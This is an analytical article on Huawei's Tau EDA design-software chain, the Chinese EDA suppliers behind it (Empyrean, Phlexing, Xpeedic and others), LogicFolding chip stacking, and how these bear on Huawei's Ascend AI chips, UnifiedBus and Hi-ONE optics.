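All three large suppliers sell software for stacked chips. Cadence describes its Integrity 3D-IC as a single platform for planning, layout and analysis. It can take the netlist of a flat chip, generate several ways of stacking it and select the best one. It connects to Cadence's established placement and routing tool and analyses heat, power and timing. Synopsys says its 3DIC Compiler covers everything from first exploration to sign-off, and has adapted it to an Intel technology that joins neighbouring dies through a small silicon bridge. Siemens' *Innovator3D IC design* focuses on chiplets (small dies combined in one package) and on the package itself.

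Tom's Hardware argues that the Synopsys and Cadence products solve a different problem, because they combine separate dies while LogicFolding splits the logic within a single chip. But Xpeedic, a Chinese company that makes design software for packages and stacked chips, told 半导体产业纵横 that chiplets, ordinary stacked chips and LogicFolding apply the same idea at increasingly fine scales. The description of Cadence's platform supports Xpeedic's view, since a tool that divides a flat netlist between dies already does part of what LogicFolding requires. It's unclear from the announcement, though, whether the platform can divide a single slow path cell by cell.

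Shi and colleagues consider both Integrity 3D-IC and 3DIC Compiler to be at an early stage of maturity, which is one reason researchers still adapt flat-chip tools. Their judgement deserves some caution, because they are promoting an open-source alternative and two of them work for Huawei. However, Lu and colleagues, who have no such connection, agree.

Fine-grained stacking is therefore new for everyone, and Chinese research groups are among the most active in it. The American suppliers still have a large advantage, because pseudo-3D methods are only as good as the flat-chip tools they use. Even Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, built their flow on Synopsys and Cadence software. A Chinese supplier has to improve its flat-chip placement and routing while adding support for the third dimension. Hutcheson calls the progress of China's design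 software companies the biggest unknown in Huawei's strategy.

Huawei has a stronger motive than its competitors. Zhang Wenyao, an analyst at Huachuang Securities, told 中国电子报 that companies outside mainland China were cautious about the Tau scaling law because they could keep shrinking transistors. American suppliers have little reason to hurry to support cell-by-cell folding if few of their customers ask for it.

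### The methods Huawei promised to publish

He Tingbo wrote in May that Huawei had developed preliminary internal tools with useful results, and that it would publish details of the methodology "in the coming months". It did not appear to have done so by early December. Her September paper explains what the tools should achieve for heat, but not how they divide a circuit or place its cells. *Open3DBench*, which has two Huawei authors, provides a full description and the code, but it first appeared in March 2025, more than a year before her promise.

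The September paper suggests that the software limits what Huawei can build. He Tingbo writes that folding a CPU core takes meticulous design, advanced design tools and long verification, and that most of this work is still to be done. Better tools might therefore let Huawei fold more of its next chips even if the bonding process stayed the same. GloryEX and GloryBolt can help with part of this by calculating wire delays and supply voltages in an existing layout. Another program has to assign each cell to a die, and Huawei has not said whether Tau EDA includes one.

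## How much of the design flow can Chinese tools cover?

Chinese suppliers have at least one program, finished or in development, for every stage of the design flow. Few of these programs have documented support for 7-nanometre processes, although Huawei has been selling 7-nanometre chips made in China since 2023. Huawei has not named most of the programs in Tau EDA, so the suppliers' catalogues are the best guide to what the suite could contain.

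Empyrean (华大九天) is the largest of these suppliers. The state-owned group China Electronics holds 34% of its shares and the national chip fund holds another 8%, according to Empyrean's annual filing (华大九天, 2026). Most of the others specialise. UniVista and X-Epic concentrate on simulating and checking code, Giga Design Automation on synthesis, placement and routing, and Xpeedic on packages and stacked chips. In *国产 EDA 并购潮涌，AI+先进制程驱动“芯片之母”崛起*, a report for the broker China Galaxy Securities, 吴 and 胡 (2025) classify all four as makers of single tools and name no manufacturing process or customer for any of them.

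Two listed companies, Semitronix and Primarius, work closer to manufacturing. Semitronix sells software and machines for measuring test circuits on finished wafers, and Primarius turns measurements into transistor models. Both can help a foundry make its PDK more accurate, but neither can fill a gap in placement or routing.

The best public evidence that a tool works is a foundry's certificate, because the foundry has tested the tool on a particular process. A named customer is weaker evidence, and the supplier's own description is weaker still.

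| Stage | Established tools | Chinese candidates | Most advanced process documented | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the code | VCS, Xcelium | Hima Sim (Empyrean), UniVista, X-Epic | Not stated; matters little here | Company's word |
| Synthesis | Design Compiler | Giga Design Automation, Easy-Logic | Not stated | Company's word |
| Placement and routing | Fusion Compiler, Innovus | Giga Design Automation, 芯行纪 | Not stated | Empyrean concedes that Chinese tools lag |
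| Parasitic extraction | StarRC | GloryEX (Phlexing), RCExplorer (Empyrean) | Not stated | Huawei's chip project for GloryEX |
| Timing analysis | PrimeTime | Hima Time (Empyrean) | Not stated | Company's word |
| Power analysis | RedHawk-SC, Voltus | GloryBolt (Phlexing), Hima EMIR and Patron (Empyrean) | 14 nm, for Patron | Foundry certificate for Patron; Huawei's chip project for GloryBolt |
| Layout checks | Calibre | Argus (Empyrean) | 28 nm | Foundry certificate |
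| Simulation of transistors | HSPICE (Synopsys), Spectre (Cadence) | ALPS (Empyrean), Primarius | 4 nm, for ALPS | Foundry certificate |
| Stacked chips | 3DIC Compiler, Integrity 3D-IC | Argus 3DIC (Empyrean), Xpeedic, Peking University | Not stated | Company's word; unnamed customers |

Empyrean's best certificates are for ALPS, a simulator that calculates the currents and voltages in small circuits transistor by transistor. Engineers use such simulators to check analogue circuits and to produce the delay tables for standard gates. ALPS is certified for 8, 5 and 4 nanometre processes. The filing doesn't name the foundry, but Samsung sells processes with all three names, so the certificates probably come from Samsung, which can't freely make chips for Huawei. They still show that Chinese engineers can write software that satisfies a leading foundry when they have access to its data.

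Argus, which checks finished layouts, is certified only for 28 nanometres, but companies may also use it for newer processes. SMIC is on the Entity List and has little reason to advertise which Chinese tools work with its 7-nanometre process.

Wu and Hu's assessment is more favourable overall. They say Chinese tools for digital circuits generally support 14 nanometres and some support 7, citing a paper by Liu Weiping, Empyrean's chairman, and his colleagues. Huawei also claimed 14 nanometres for its tools in 2023.

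### The weakest stages

Chinese tools look weakest in placement and routing. In October 2025, the broker's note *华大九天 (301269)* called this the only core digital tool that Empyrean still lacked. A year later, Empyrean invested 149 million yuan in 芯行纪, which develops such software, and conceded that Chinese products lagged behind foreign ones. This gap matters more than most because placement and routing produces the layout, which later tools only examine. Accurate checks can't make a poor layout faster, whereas a team can make up for an inaccurate checking tool with a larger safety margin or a test chip.

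Empyrean plans to fill its gap in synthesis through another acquisition. It would pay about 219 million yuan ($33 million) for control of Easy-Logic, which specialises in optimising digital logic (Li, 2026, *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps*). Empyrean also hopes its recent deals will close a gap in verification (Li, 2026, *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*). 吴 and 胡 are more optimistic, writing that some Chinese suppliers can already compete with foreign ones in synthesis, formal verification and layout checks. They may be right about companies other than Empyrean, but they name no products or tests.

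Empyrean introduced Hima Time for final timing checks in 2025. The filing lists no foundry certificate for it. A design team that switches from PrimeTime has to rely on a new program for the last decision before it pays for masks.

Small weaknesses in several tools add up. In the running-total circuit from the first section, the slowest path took 325 of the 333 picoseconds available at 3 GHz. Suppose a weaker synthesis tool makes the adder's gates 5% slower, which adds 5.5 picoseconds, and a weaker layout adds 10% to the wire delay, or 14 picoseconds. Suppose the team also raises its safety margin from 25 to 40 picoseconds because it doesn't fully trust the timing tool. The path would then need 359.5 picoseconds, so the clock couldn't exceed 2.78 GHz, 7% below the target. That loss would cancel more than half of the nearly 13% increase in clock frequency that Huawei achieved with its first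 stacked phone chip.

### What does 80% coverage mean?

Liu Weiping told the newspaper 中国证券报 (2026) that chipmakers need just over 60 core tools from the start of a design to the final test of the packaged chip. He said Empyrean had mature tools in 80% of all categories, which would leave about a dozen missing. In its filing, Empyrean also claims 80%, but only for the main digital tools. The paper by Liu and his colleagues gives 80% for digital tools from all Chinese suppliers together. Either the other suppliers add nothing to Empyrean's coverage of digital tools, or these figures are loose estimates.

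The share of tool categories covered is a poor measure of whether a company can design a chip. A supplier with nine out of ten digital tools has 90% coverage, but if the missing tool is placement and routing, its customers can't produce a layout without buying from someone else. The figure also doesn't show how good the tools are. Liu distinguishes usable tools from ones that are good to use, and expects Chinese suppliers to need another three to five years to reach the second level in mainstream processes.

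### Argus for stacked chips

Empyrean has extended its layout checker to stacked chips under the name Argus 3DIC. In *China's chip design software firms back Huawei's new scaling law*, Cao reported in June 2026 that Empyrean had recently unveiled the platform and called 3D chip technology "a key carrier" for the Tau scaling law. But the April filing lists Argus 3DIC as a 2025 launch, before Huawei made the law public. Empyrean may have presented a new version in June or described an existing product in more topical terms.

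A checker for stacked chips has to compare two layouts in their bonded position. The factory turns one wafer over before bonding, so the tool has to mirror that wafer's coordinates. On a die 11.13 millimetres wide, like those in Kirin 2026, a pad 2 millimetres from the left edge of the upper die ends up 9.13 millimetres from the left edge of the stack. If one layout were off by a single pad position, or 1.5 micrometres, signals could reach the wrong pads even though each die passed its own checks. The tool therefore has to trace connections through the pads and compare them with the netlist for the whole stack.

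Argus 3DIC is a checker, so it can find such mistakes in a finished design but does not decide which gates go on which die. Empyrean describes it as a platform for combining different dies in one package, which usually requires far fewer connections than LogicFolding. The filing does not include a maximum number of pads or a certificate for a bonding process.

Liu told 中国证券报 that Empyrean also offers a "true 3D" package for design and verification, and that customers, whom he didn't name, had used it for successful tapeouts. In the same interview, he listed 3D placement and routing, cross-die checks and reliability analysis among the problems that tools for LogicFolding still have to solve.

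### Four to five years?

The analysts in Cao's article expected Chinese suppliers to find it hard to catch up with their American rivals. According to a summary of their reasons by the Korean news site Digital Today, the research firm ICwise said it was difficult to place, power and time circuits in several layers with tools made for flat chips, and that research teams outside China were also at an early stage. ICwise estimated that tools suitable for mass production would take at least four to five years, or until mid-2030 to mid-2031 at the earliest.

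Huawei began selling a mass-produced LogicFolding chip only three months after that forecast. ICwise could still be right, because a large company can get one chip into production with internal programs, manual work and long verification, but a commercial tool has to work on other companies' circuits without its developers there to help. The forecast is therefore more relevant to whether other companies can adopt LogicFolding than to whether Huawei can.

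SemiAnalysis raised a broader doubt, arguing that competitive design tools are as hard to build as an advanced manufacturing process because software can keep getting more complex without reaching a physical limit. The comparison is useful for judging the effort involved, but a Chinese software company can hire programmers and buy ordinary computers, whereas a Chinese foundry can't legally buy the most advanced lithography machines.

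Others in the industry agree that the tools are a bottleneck. Han Chaoyang, a vice president of the Chinese AI chip company ListenAI, said that China needs its own design and simulation tools to put Tau scaling into practice, and that Huawei can't solve this problem alone. Cang Wei, a vice president of Xpeedic, told CGTN that China must strengthen its software for designing whole systems. Xpeedic sells such software, so Cang has a commercial interest in making that argument.

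Wu Mingyuan, an analyst at Huachuang Securities, was more hopeful. He expects Chinese suppliers to move from filling gaps left by foreign products to working with their users on tools for Chinese processes. He expects companies with manufacturing data and close ties to foundries to benefit most, so he named Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix as the likely winners.

### How large are the Chinese suppliers?

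The table converts yuan into dollars at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The figures for Synopsys and Cadence come from 吴 and 胡, who also give the shares of revenue used in the research estimates.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Research spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synopsys | Financial year 2025 | $7.05 billion | about $2.5 billion | 35% |
| Cadence | 2024 | $4.64 billion | at least $1.4 billion | over 30% |
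| Empyrean | 2025 | $184 million | $119 million | 65% |
| Primarius | 2024 | $58 million | not given | not given |

Siemens doesn't publish separate figures for its design software. Cadence's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.34 billion, seven times Empyrean's for the whole year. Synopsys spends as much on research in about two and a half weeks as Empyrean does in a year. That somewhat exaggerates the research gap, because Synopsys also develops circuit designs and engineering software, and Chinese engineers generally earn less. But China's entire design software industry employs only about 8,000 people, according to 吴 and 胡.

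Empyrean can't easily spend more from its own income. Its profit fell 44% to 61 million yuan in 2025, and it would have made a small loss without subsidies and other one-off items. In the first quarter of 2026 it lost 73 million yuan and spent 84% of its revenue on research. Its state shareholders may tolerate such losses longer than private investors would.

Estimates of Chinese suppliers' share of their home market differ. Liu puts it at 20% and hopes for at least half within three to five years. 吴 and 胡 cite 2024 figures in which Empyrean has 5.9% and five foreign companies together have 85.8%, which leaves at most 14.2% for all Chinese suppliers, including Empyrean.

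Revenue also suggests that 20% is high. 吴 and 胡's market forecast implies EDA sales in China of about 18.5 billion yuan in 2025, so a 20% share would be 3.7 billion. Digital Today reports that the three listed Chinese companies had combined revenue of $308 million last year, or about 2.2 billion yuan. The unlisted companies would have to earn the remaining 1.5 billion, which is more than Empyrean earned. That is possible, but 吴 and 胡 count fewer than ten Chinese suppliers with revenue above 100 million yuan. The listed companies' total also includes sales abroad and, in Semitronix's case, sales of test machines.

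Liu's target looks ambitious too. To raise their share from 20% to 50%, Chinese suppliers would have to increase their revenue by 20% a year for five years, or by 36% a year for three, even if the market didn't grow. Empyrean grew by 21% in 2024 but by only 8% in 2025, when Washington cut off all Chinese customers for five weeks. In the October 2025 note, the broker attributed the weak growth to the timing of orders and considered demand for replacement tools strong. But Empyrean's revenue grew by only about 10% in the first quarter of 2026.

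### What stands in the way?

American suppliers have worked with leading foundries for decades. 吴 and 胡 note that foundries rarely spare time for small or young competitors. Empyrean has made some progress, with process design kits that cover more than 70% of the process generations Chinese foundries offer. But most of those processes are probably older ones, and the company doesn't say whether they include SMIC's 7-nanometre process.

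Suppliers also need customers who design difficult chips. Empyrean has more than 700 customers, who developed over 4,000 chips with its help in 2025, so it gets plenty of feedback, but it lacks feedback on the most advanced digital designs. 吴 and 胡 estimate that foreign tools have 90% of the Chinese market below 5 nanometres, so foreign suppliers learn from most of the mistakes made in those designs.

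More than 100 Chinese companies develop chip design software, and their programs use different data formats and interfaces. The companies also duplicate one another's work. Empyrean and Phlexing both sell programs for extraction and power analysis, while placement and routing remains a gap. Mergers could help, as they did in the United States, where Synopsys alone has made more than 80 acquisitions. But rewriting an acquired product to share data with the buyer's other tools takes longer than buying the company.

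Licensed circuit designs are another obstacle. Wu and Hu write that a chip designer who licenses ready-made circuit blocks from one supplier usually has to use that supplier's tools too. Huawei designs many of its own blocks, so this probably affects it less than it affects smaller companies.

### What could speed things up?

In December 2025, 吴 and 胡 found that Chinese suppliers lacked a leading chip designer to test their tools on real projects and report the problems. Huawei now does this, and it can also persuade a foundry and several software companies to work on the same fault. If a path is slower on the manufactured chip than in the timing report, the cause may be the extraction tool, the timing tool or the foundry's data. Three companies could argue about this for months, but a customer they all depend on can make them compare their numbers. However, the tools may come to fit Huawei's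 methods so closely that other designers find them hard to use.

Protected demand has helped Chinese design software before. In 1986, when a Western embargo kept the newest programs out of China, 17 institutions began developing their own system, Panda. 吴 and 胡 report that the version completed in 1993 had 28 tools and 1.8 million lines of code, cost a tenth as much as comparable foreign software and was used to design nearly 200 chips. They estimated that China was then about five years behind. After the embargo ended in 1994, Cadence and Synopsys entered the market with low prices and free copies, and Chinese development stalled for about 15 years. Empyrean later took over Panda's technology.

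A ban on American software creates customers for Chinese suppliers only while it lasts. Huawei has been under one since 2019 and will keep buying Chinese tools. Most other Chinese designers can still buy American software for older processes, and Empyrean's slow growth suggests that many of them do. Unlike their predecessors in 1994, however, they have a reason to sustain a Chinese alternative because of the 2025 cut-off.

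AI could shorten the work further. Empyrean says that AI agents cut one design task from four weeks to one, according to PurePC's *Chiński gigant EDA stawia na agentową AI* (2026). That task was part of designing a chip, not writing design software, but AI agents are well suited to writing design software because many changes to it can be tested automatically. An agent can change a placement program, run it on a thousand circuits and keep the change if the wires get shorter or the slowest paths get faster. It can also test changes to an extraction program by comparing the results with those of a field solver. Placement and routing, where Chinese suppliers are weakest, has some of the clearest automatic tests.

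Steps that depend on a factory limit how much AI can speed up tool development. Suppose a reliable tool takes four years to develop, half spent on code and half on making and measuring test chips. If AI made the coding four times faster, the total would fall to two and a half years. Liu names two obstacles to AI in design software: the shortage of good design and process data, and the cost of computing power. American suppliers can also use AI, and Synopsys is developing its own design model with OpenAI. AI will therefore probably help Chinese suppliers reach a usable standard sooner, but it won't necessarily help them catch up with the leaders.

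### What does connecting the tools solve?

Huawei has linked its suppliers' programs and so dealt with the problem of incompatible formats for at least one set of tools. If seven programs all had to exchange data directly with one another, they would need 21 connections, while a common format would reduce that to seven. A working chain also makes individual tools easier to improve, because Huawei can replace one program, run the same chip design again and see whether the result gets better or worse.

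Keeping the chain working requires continual testing. If seven suppliers each released four updates a year, Huawei would have to test a new version with the rest of the chain about every two weeks. Synopsys does this work in-house for its customers. Empyrean wants to do the same and has already moved its own tools to a common database, which Liu considers essential for LogicFolding. Chinese chip designers may therefore end up with two competing options, a single supplier's platform and a chain that Huawei maintains, though 凤凰网 mentions no plan to offer Tau EDA to other companies.

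Connecting programs doesn't make any of them more accurate. If the placement tool produces wires that are 10% too long, the other tools will receive that layout faster and in the right format, but the chip will still be slow. Connecting the programs also doesn't give the suppliers measurements from an advanced factory. To get those, Huawei and its partners need the foundry's cooperation and enough manufactured chips to compare with the tools' calculations.

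## What would the toolchain change for Huawei's AI chips?

Tau EDA will probably add little to the speed or number of Huawei's AI chips before about 2030. Factories and memory suppliers limit output today, and Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in these chips until the end of the decade. Until then, the toolchain is mainly a fallback in case Huawei loses whatever American design software it can still use.

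### Many weaker chips

Huawei admits that it can't build processors as fast as Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*. It makes up for this by joining thousands of its Ascend chips into a SuperPoD, a system in which every chip can read the others' memory.

The table gives computing speed in petaflops (million billion calculations per second) for 8-bit numbers (FP8), a compact format common in AI. The memory figures for the 950 chips come from 东方财富网's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示自研HBM、逻辑堆叠等技术* (2026), and those for the 960DT come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

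| Chip | Availability | FP8 petaflops | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | In volume production | 1 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Volume supply expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | about 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 2 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |

The two 950 chips compute equally fast but suit different work. When an AI model writes text, it produces one word fragment at a time and rereads its stored numbers, called weights, for each fragment. If it uses 100 billion one-byte weights, reading them takes 63 milliseconds on the 950PR, 25 on the 950DT and 10 on the 960DT, and a faster processor would barely help. When the model reads a prompt, it handles many fragments at once and uses each weight many times, so the 950PR's slower, cheaper memory is enough.

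In September 2026, Huawei (2026) presented the Atlas 960E, a SuperPoD with the new chip generation. Converge Digest describes Huawei's earlier plans, from September 2025.

| System | Chips | FP8 exaflops (thousands of petaflops) | Petaflops per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 8 | 0.98 |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 | 1.95 |
| Atlas 960, as planned in 2025 | 15,488 | 30 | 1.94 |
| Nvidia NVL144, from Huawei's comparison | 144 | 1.2 | 8.3 |

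The Nvidia row is based on Xu Zhijun's claim, quoted by World Energy, that the Atlas 950 has 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL144 and 6.7 times the computing power. The NVL144 belongs to Nvidia's Rubin generation, which Tom's Hardware names as Huawei's competitor for 2026 and 2027. The 144 in its name is the number of pieces of silicon, and Nvidia puts two in each package, so one package delivers about 17 petaflops. Huawei would need eight or nine 960DTs to match one package.

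Huawei's 960DT trails Nvidia's Rubin by less in memory than in computing speed. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that a Rubin package would have 288 gigabytes of memory and 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The 960DT has the same capacity and 44% of the bandwidth, but only 12% of the computing speed. *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980* (Violante, 2026) describes the chip as a bet on bandwidth over raw computing power.

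Xu's comparison also favors Huawei because it sets the Atlas 950, a system of 8,192 chips, against a single Nvidia rack. Seven such racks would deliver slightly more computing power. But Huawei can offer a larger group of chips that share memory directly, which helps with models too big for one rack.

*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) puts systems with 15,488 chips at up to 120 exaflops, four times the figure in the 2025 plan. Most of the difference probably comes from the number format. The 960E is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with FP8, and at its 4-bit speed, 15,488 chips would reach about 60 exaflops. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that another variant, the 960PR, is twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as Huawei had led people to expect.

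Several SuperPoDs can form a cluster. According to 杨 (2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, a cluster can have up to 512,000 chips with a two-level network and up to one million with a more elaborate one. These are design limits, and Huawei's deliveries are far smaller. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 SuperPoDs with the older Ascend 910C have been deployed. Each has at most 384 chips, so 1,000 of them contain at most 384,000.

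### One protocol for the whole system

Data travel time matters more in a SuperPoD than in a phone. He Tingbo writes that moving data takes over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster. If so, halving the energy for data movement would save over 40% of the total, while halving the energy for computing would save less than 10%. She doesn't separate movement within chips, which design tools can reduce, from movement between chips, which depends mostly on the network.

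In a conventional cluster, data moving between chips passes through separate systems that connect a chip to its host computer, chips within a cabinet, and cabinets to each other. Each system has its own protocol, so the data has to be repackaged, stored briefly and acknowledged at every transition. UnifiedBus, Huawei's system for connecting AI chips, uses one protocol throughout. A chip can access a memory address on another chip much as it accesses one in its own memory, and hardware instead of software keeps copies of the data consistent.

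According to He Tingbo, this cuts the time for reaching remote memory from tens of microseconds to about 100 nanoseconds. The benefit depends on the size of the message. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the 950PR's connection speed as 2 terabytes per second. Suppose that half of this is available in each direction, and that the old delay was 50 microseconds:

| Message | Transfer alone | With a 50 µs delay | With a 0.1 µs delay | Speed-up |
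|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 0.01 µs | 50.01 µs | 0.11 µs | 455 times |
| 1 megabyte | 1 µs | 51 µs | 1.1 µs | 46 times |
| 1 gigabyte | 1,000 µs | 1,050 µs | 1,000.1 µs | 1.05 times |

Chips that split a model between them can gain a lot of speed because they exchange many small messages, but copying a large block of data barely gets faster.

The baseline for the comparison favors Huawei. Tens of microseconds are typical of general-purpose network software, but AI clusters usually bypass most of that software and take only a few microseconds. The improvement over such a cluster would be a few dozen times.

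Distance also adds delay. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre through glass fibre, so a request and its answer need 100 nanoseconds over a 10-metre link and a microsecond over 100 metres, even if the switches and memory take no time. He Tingbo's figure can therefore hold within a rack or between nearby racks, but not across a large hall. In her conclusion she gives hundreds of nanoseconds instead.

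### Light instead of copper

Copper cables work well when an AI chip sends 400 gigabits per second. At several terabits per second, they become too thick and too short to connect thousands of chips. Hi-ONE, Huawei's optical link, turns the electrical signals into light close to the chip's package, an arrangement called near-packaged optics. The electrical signal then travels about 5 centimetres instead of 100, and the light can travel 100 metres.

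He Tingbo's May paper gives Hi-ONE a capacity of 8 terabits per second. The version Huawei launched in September carries 7.2 terabits, over 36 channels of 200 gigabits each. Telecompaper's *Huawei debuts 3.2 Tbps and 7.2 Tbps near-packaged optical transceivers* reports that Huawei would first deploy a 3.2-terabit version, later in 2026, and compares the 7.2-terabit version with a 6.4-terabit product from the American company Broadcom. Huawei is therefore competitive in optics, where it has decades of experience from telecoms equipment and doesn't depend on the smallest transistors.

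In the Atlas 960E, 5,500 Hi-ONE units replace 48,000 conventional optical modules of 800 gigabits per second each. Their total capacity is 39.6 petabits per second, slightly more than the 38.4 of the modules they replace. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or 134 watts per AI chip. It also expects the system to run twice as long without a fault, which is plausible because far fewer modules can fail.

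Neither UnifiedBus nor Hi-ONE needs LogicFolding. Engineers still have to design chips for both and run the usual extraction, timing and power checks, but the protocol and the optics account for most of the time and energy saved. So the parts of the Tau scaling law that already help Huawei's AI systems depend least on new design tools.

### The edge problem

He Tingbo expects a different obstacle, the limited room for connections along the processor's edges, to become decisive around 2030. In today's AI chips, the processor lies in the middle of the package, with memory and data links along the processor's edges and voltage regulators around the package. Doubling the side length of a square processor quadruples its computing power, which grows with area, but only doubles the room for connections, which grows with perimeter.

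A chip like the 950DT, with 1 petaflop and 4 terabytes per second, can do 250 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte. The next table enlarges it:

| Side length | Petaflops | Bandwidth at the edges | Calculations per byte | Bandwidth with memory on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 TB/s | 250 | 4 TB/s |
| 2 | 4 | 8 TB/s | 500 | 16 TB/s |
| 4 | 16 | 16 TB/s | 1,000 | 64 TB/s |

When a model writes text, each one-byte weight takes part in two calculations per user, a multiplication and an addition. The original chip therefore has to serve 125 users at once to keep its processor busy, and the chip with twice the side length has to serve 250. With only 125 users, half of the larger chip's computing power sits idle, and it works twice as fast as the original instead of four times as fast.

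Huawei's proposed solution, 3D Folding, moves the connections from the processor's edges to its surfaces. Memory would sit directly on the logic, joined by hybrid bonding, and power would enter from the back through regulators inside the stack. The number of connections would also grow with N², as in the last column. Space for connection pads would hardly be a constraint. At Kirin 2026's spacing of 1.5 micrometres, a processor measuring 25 by 25 millimetres has room for 278 million pads. By comparison, a stack of HBM4, the newest generation of the fast memory used in AI chips, has 2,048 data connections.

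The geometry is correct, but He Tingbo's argument holds only if each millimetre of edge always carries the same amount of data, and manufacturers have so far kept raising that amount. From the 950DT to the 960DT, memory bandwidth rises 2.4-fold while computing speed doubles, which is the opposite of the trend she describes. She is forecasting that such improvements will run out.

Companies can also avoid the problem by using more processors. Four small processors have four times the computing power and edge length of one, though they need some of that edge to communicate with each other. Huawei's SuperPoDs already work this way. 3D Folding would matter most if the links between processors became too expensive or used too much power.

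Moving everything to the surfaces conflicts with cooling, because heat also has to leave through them. If power comes in from below and memory covers the top, the memory lies between the processor and the cooler, and memory chips tolerate less heat than logic. Near-packaged optics also doesn't fit the scheme perfectly, since a Hi-ONE module sits beside the package.

### Why AI chips get LogicFolding last

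He Tingbo's timetable schedules the Ascend 950 for 2026 and LogicFolding in the Ascend 990 for around 2030. Until then, Ascend chips will combine several dies side by side, with some stacking through coarser connections. From 2030 to 2035, 3D Folding is supposed to provide most of the progress.

Huawei's 2025 roadmap scheduled the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, but Cooter (2026) reports in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* that the first version will come about nine months early. This is only weak evidence that the 990 will be early too, because the 960 doesn't need folded logic.

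The small size of phone chips is a good reason to start with them. Whole-wafer bonding pairs chips without regard to which ones work. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a plausible but invented figure, 79% of dies as large as Kirin 2026's would work, and 62% of pairs. For a die of 600 square millimetres, roughly the size of a large AI processor, the shares would be 30% and 9%. Designers can switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the chip, so the real loss would be smaller, but still much larger than for a phone chip.

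Heat increases even more steeply. The estimate for Kirin 2026 gave a temperature difference of 0.4 °C across the bonded layers for 5 watts spread over 120 square millimetres. The same formula gives 10 °C for 600 watts over 600 square millimetres, before counting hot spots. Liquid cooling removes heat from the outside of the stack but doesn't make it easier for heat to cross the layers inside.

A tool chain proven on a phone chip would need years of further work before it could handle a folded AI processor, because it would have to divide many more cells between the dies and calculate supply currents of around 1,000 amperes instead of less than 10. If a chip takes three years from the first design to volume production, Huawei's engineers have to choose their tools for the Ascend 990 in about 2027, but ICwise expected commercial tools for LogicFolding no earlier than mid-2030. If both dates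 are right, Huawei will have to design its first folded AI chip with in-house tools and a good deal of manual work, as it probably did with Kirin 2026.

### Four papers for February 2027

Huawei is already working on several pieces of 3D Folding. On 23 November 2026 the organisers of the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a leading conference for chip designers, published a draft programme with four Huawei papers. All four are scheduled for 16 February 2027 in San Francisco, and for now little more than their titles is public. IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026) lists them:

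| Subject | Main figures in the title |
|---|---|
| Phone processor with LogicFolding | Divides circuits within modules across the full chip |
| Stacked voltage regulator for AI processors | 33 amperes; saves 59 watts of system power |
| Clock generator for fast data links | 71.3 femtoseconds; 212.5 gigabits per second |
| Custom high-bandwidth memory | 4,096 data connections; five bonded wafer layers |

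The voltage regulator addresses the supply side of the edge problem. An AI processor that uses 1,000 watts at 0.75 volts draws about 1,330 amperes, which would take around 40 regulators of 33 amperes each. The power lost as this current passes through the package is I² · R, or 53 watts at a resistance of 0.03 milliohms. If the power arrives at 1.5 volts and regulators in the stack halve the voltage, the incoming current is half as large and the loss falls to 13 watts. The regulators also waste some power, so the net saving is less than 40 watts. Such a chip also needs a more demanding power analysis, because the regulators' output changes as circuits switch on and off. A program like GloryBolt would do this analysis, and Huawei could need it well before 2030.

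The clock generator controls when a link sends each pulse. At 212.5 gigabits per second and two bits per pulse, a pulse lasts 9.4 picoseconds. If the 71.3 femtoseconds in the title is the typical timing error, the error is less than 1% of a pulse's length. Huawei built the circuit from a ring of gates, which needs no bulky coils and so is easier to place in a stack.

The memory paper attracted the most attention. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor. Huawei's stack would have 4,096 data connections, which 王 (2026), in *华为定制HBM方案曝光*, points out is twice as many as in HBM4. At the same speed per connection, it would deliver twice the bandwidth. It could also match HBM4's bandwidth at half the speed, because 4,096 connections at 4 gigabits per second carry about 2 terabytes per second, the same as 2,048 at 8 gigabits. Slower connections are easier to build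 in older manufacturing processes.

Huawei also puts the memory controllers, which are normally on the processor, into the stack, leaving more of the processor for computing. But bonding whole wafers is riskier with five layers than with two. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, 59% of the stacks would be free of faulty dies, though memory makers usually include spare cells for repairs. SK Hynix, the largest HBM maker, expects the industry to adopt hybrid bonding widely with HBM4E or HBM5, one or two steps after HBM4.

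It is unclear whether this memory will appear in an Ascend chip, because a conference paper can describe a prototype. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will also present its work at the same conference, alongside Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei needs a partner like CXMT, because designing a memory stack doesn't give it a factory to make the memory chips.

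### What limits output now?

Huawei can sell more AI chips than it can make. Xu says Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of that market. On 17 September, The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that Huawei was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Four days later, Shilov reported that Huawei had shelved its global launch because demand in China exceeded supply.

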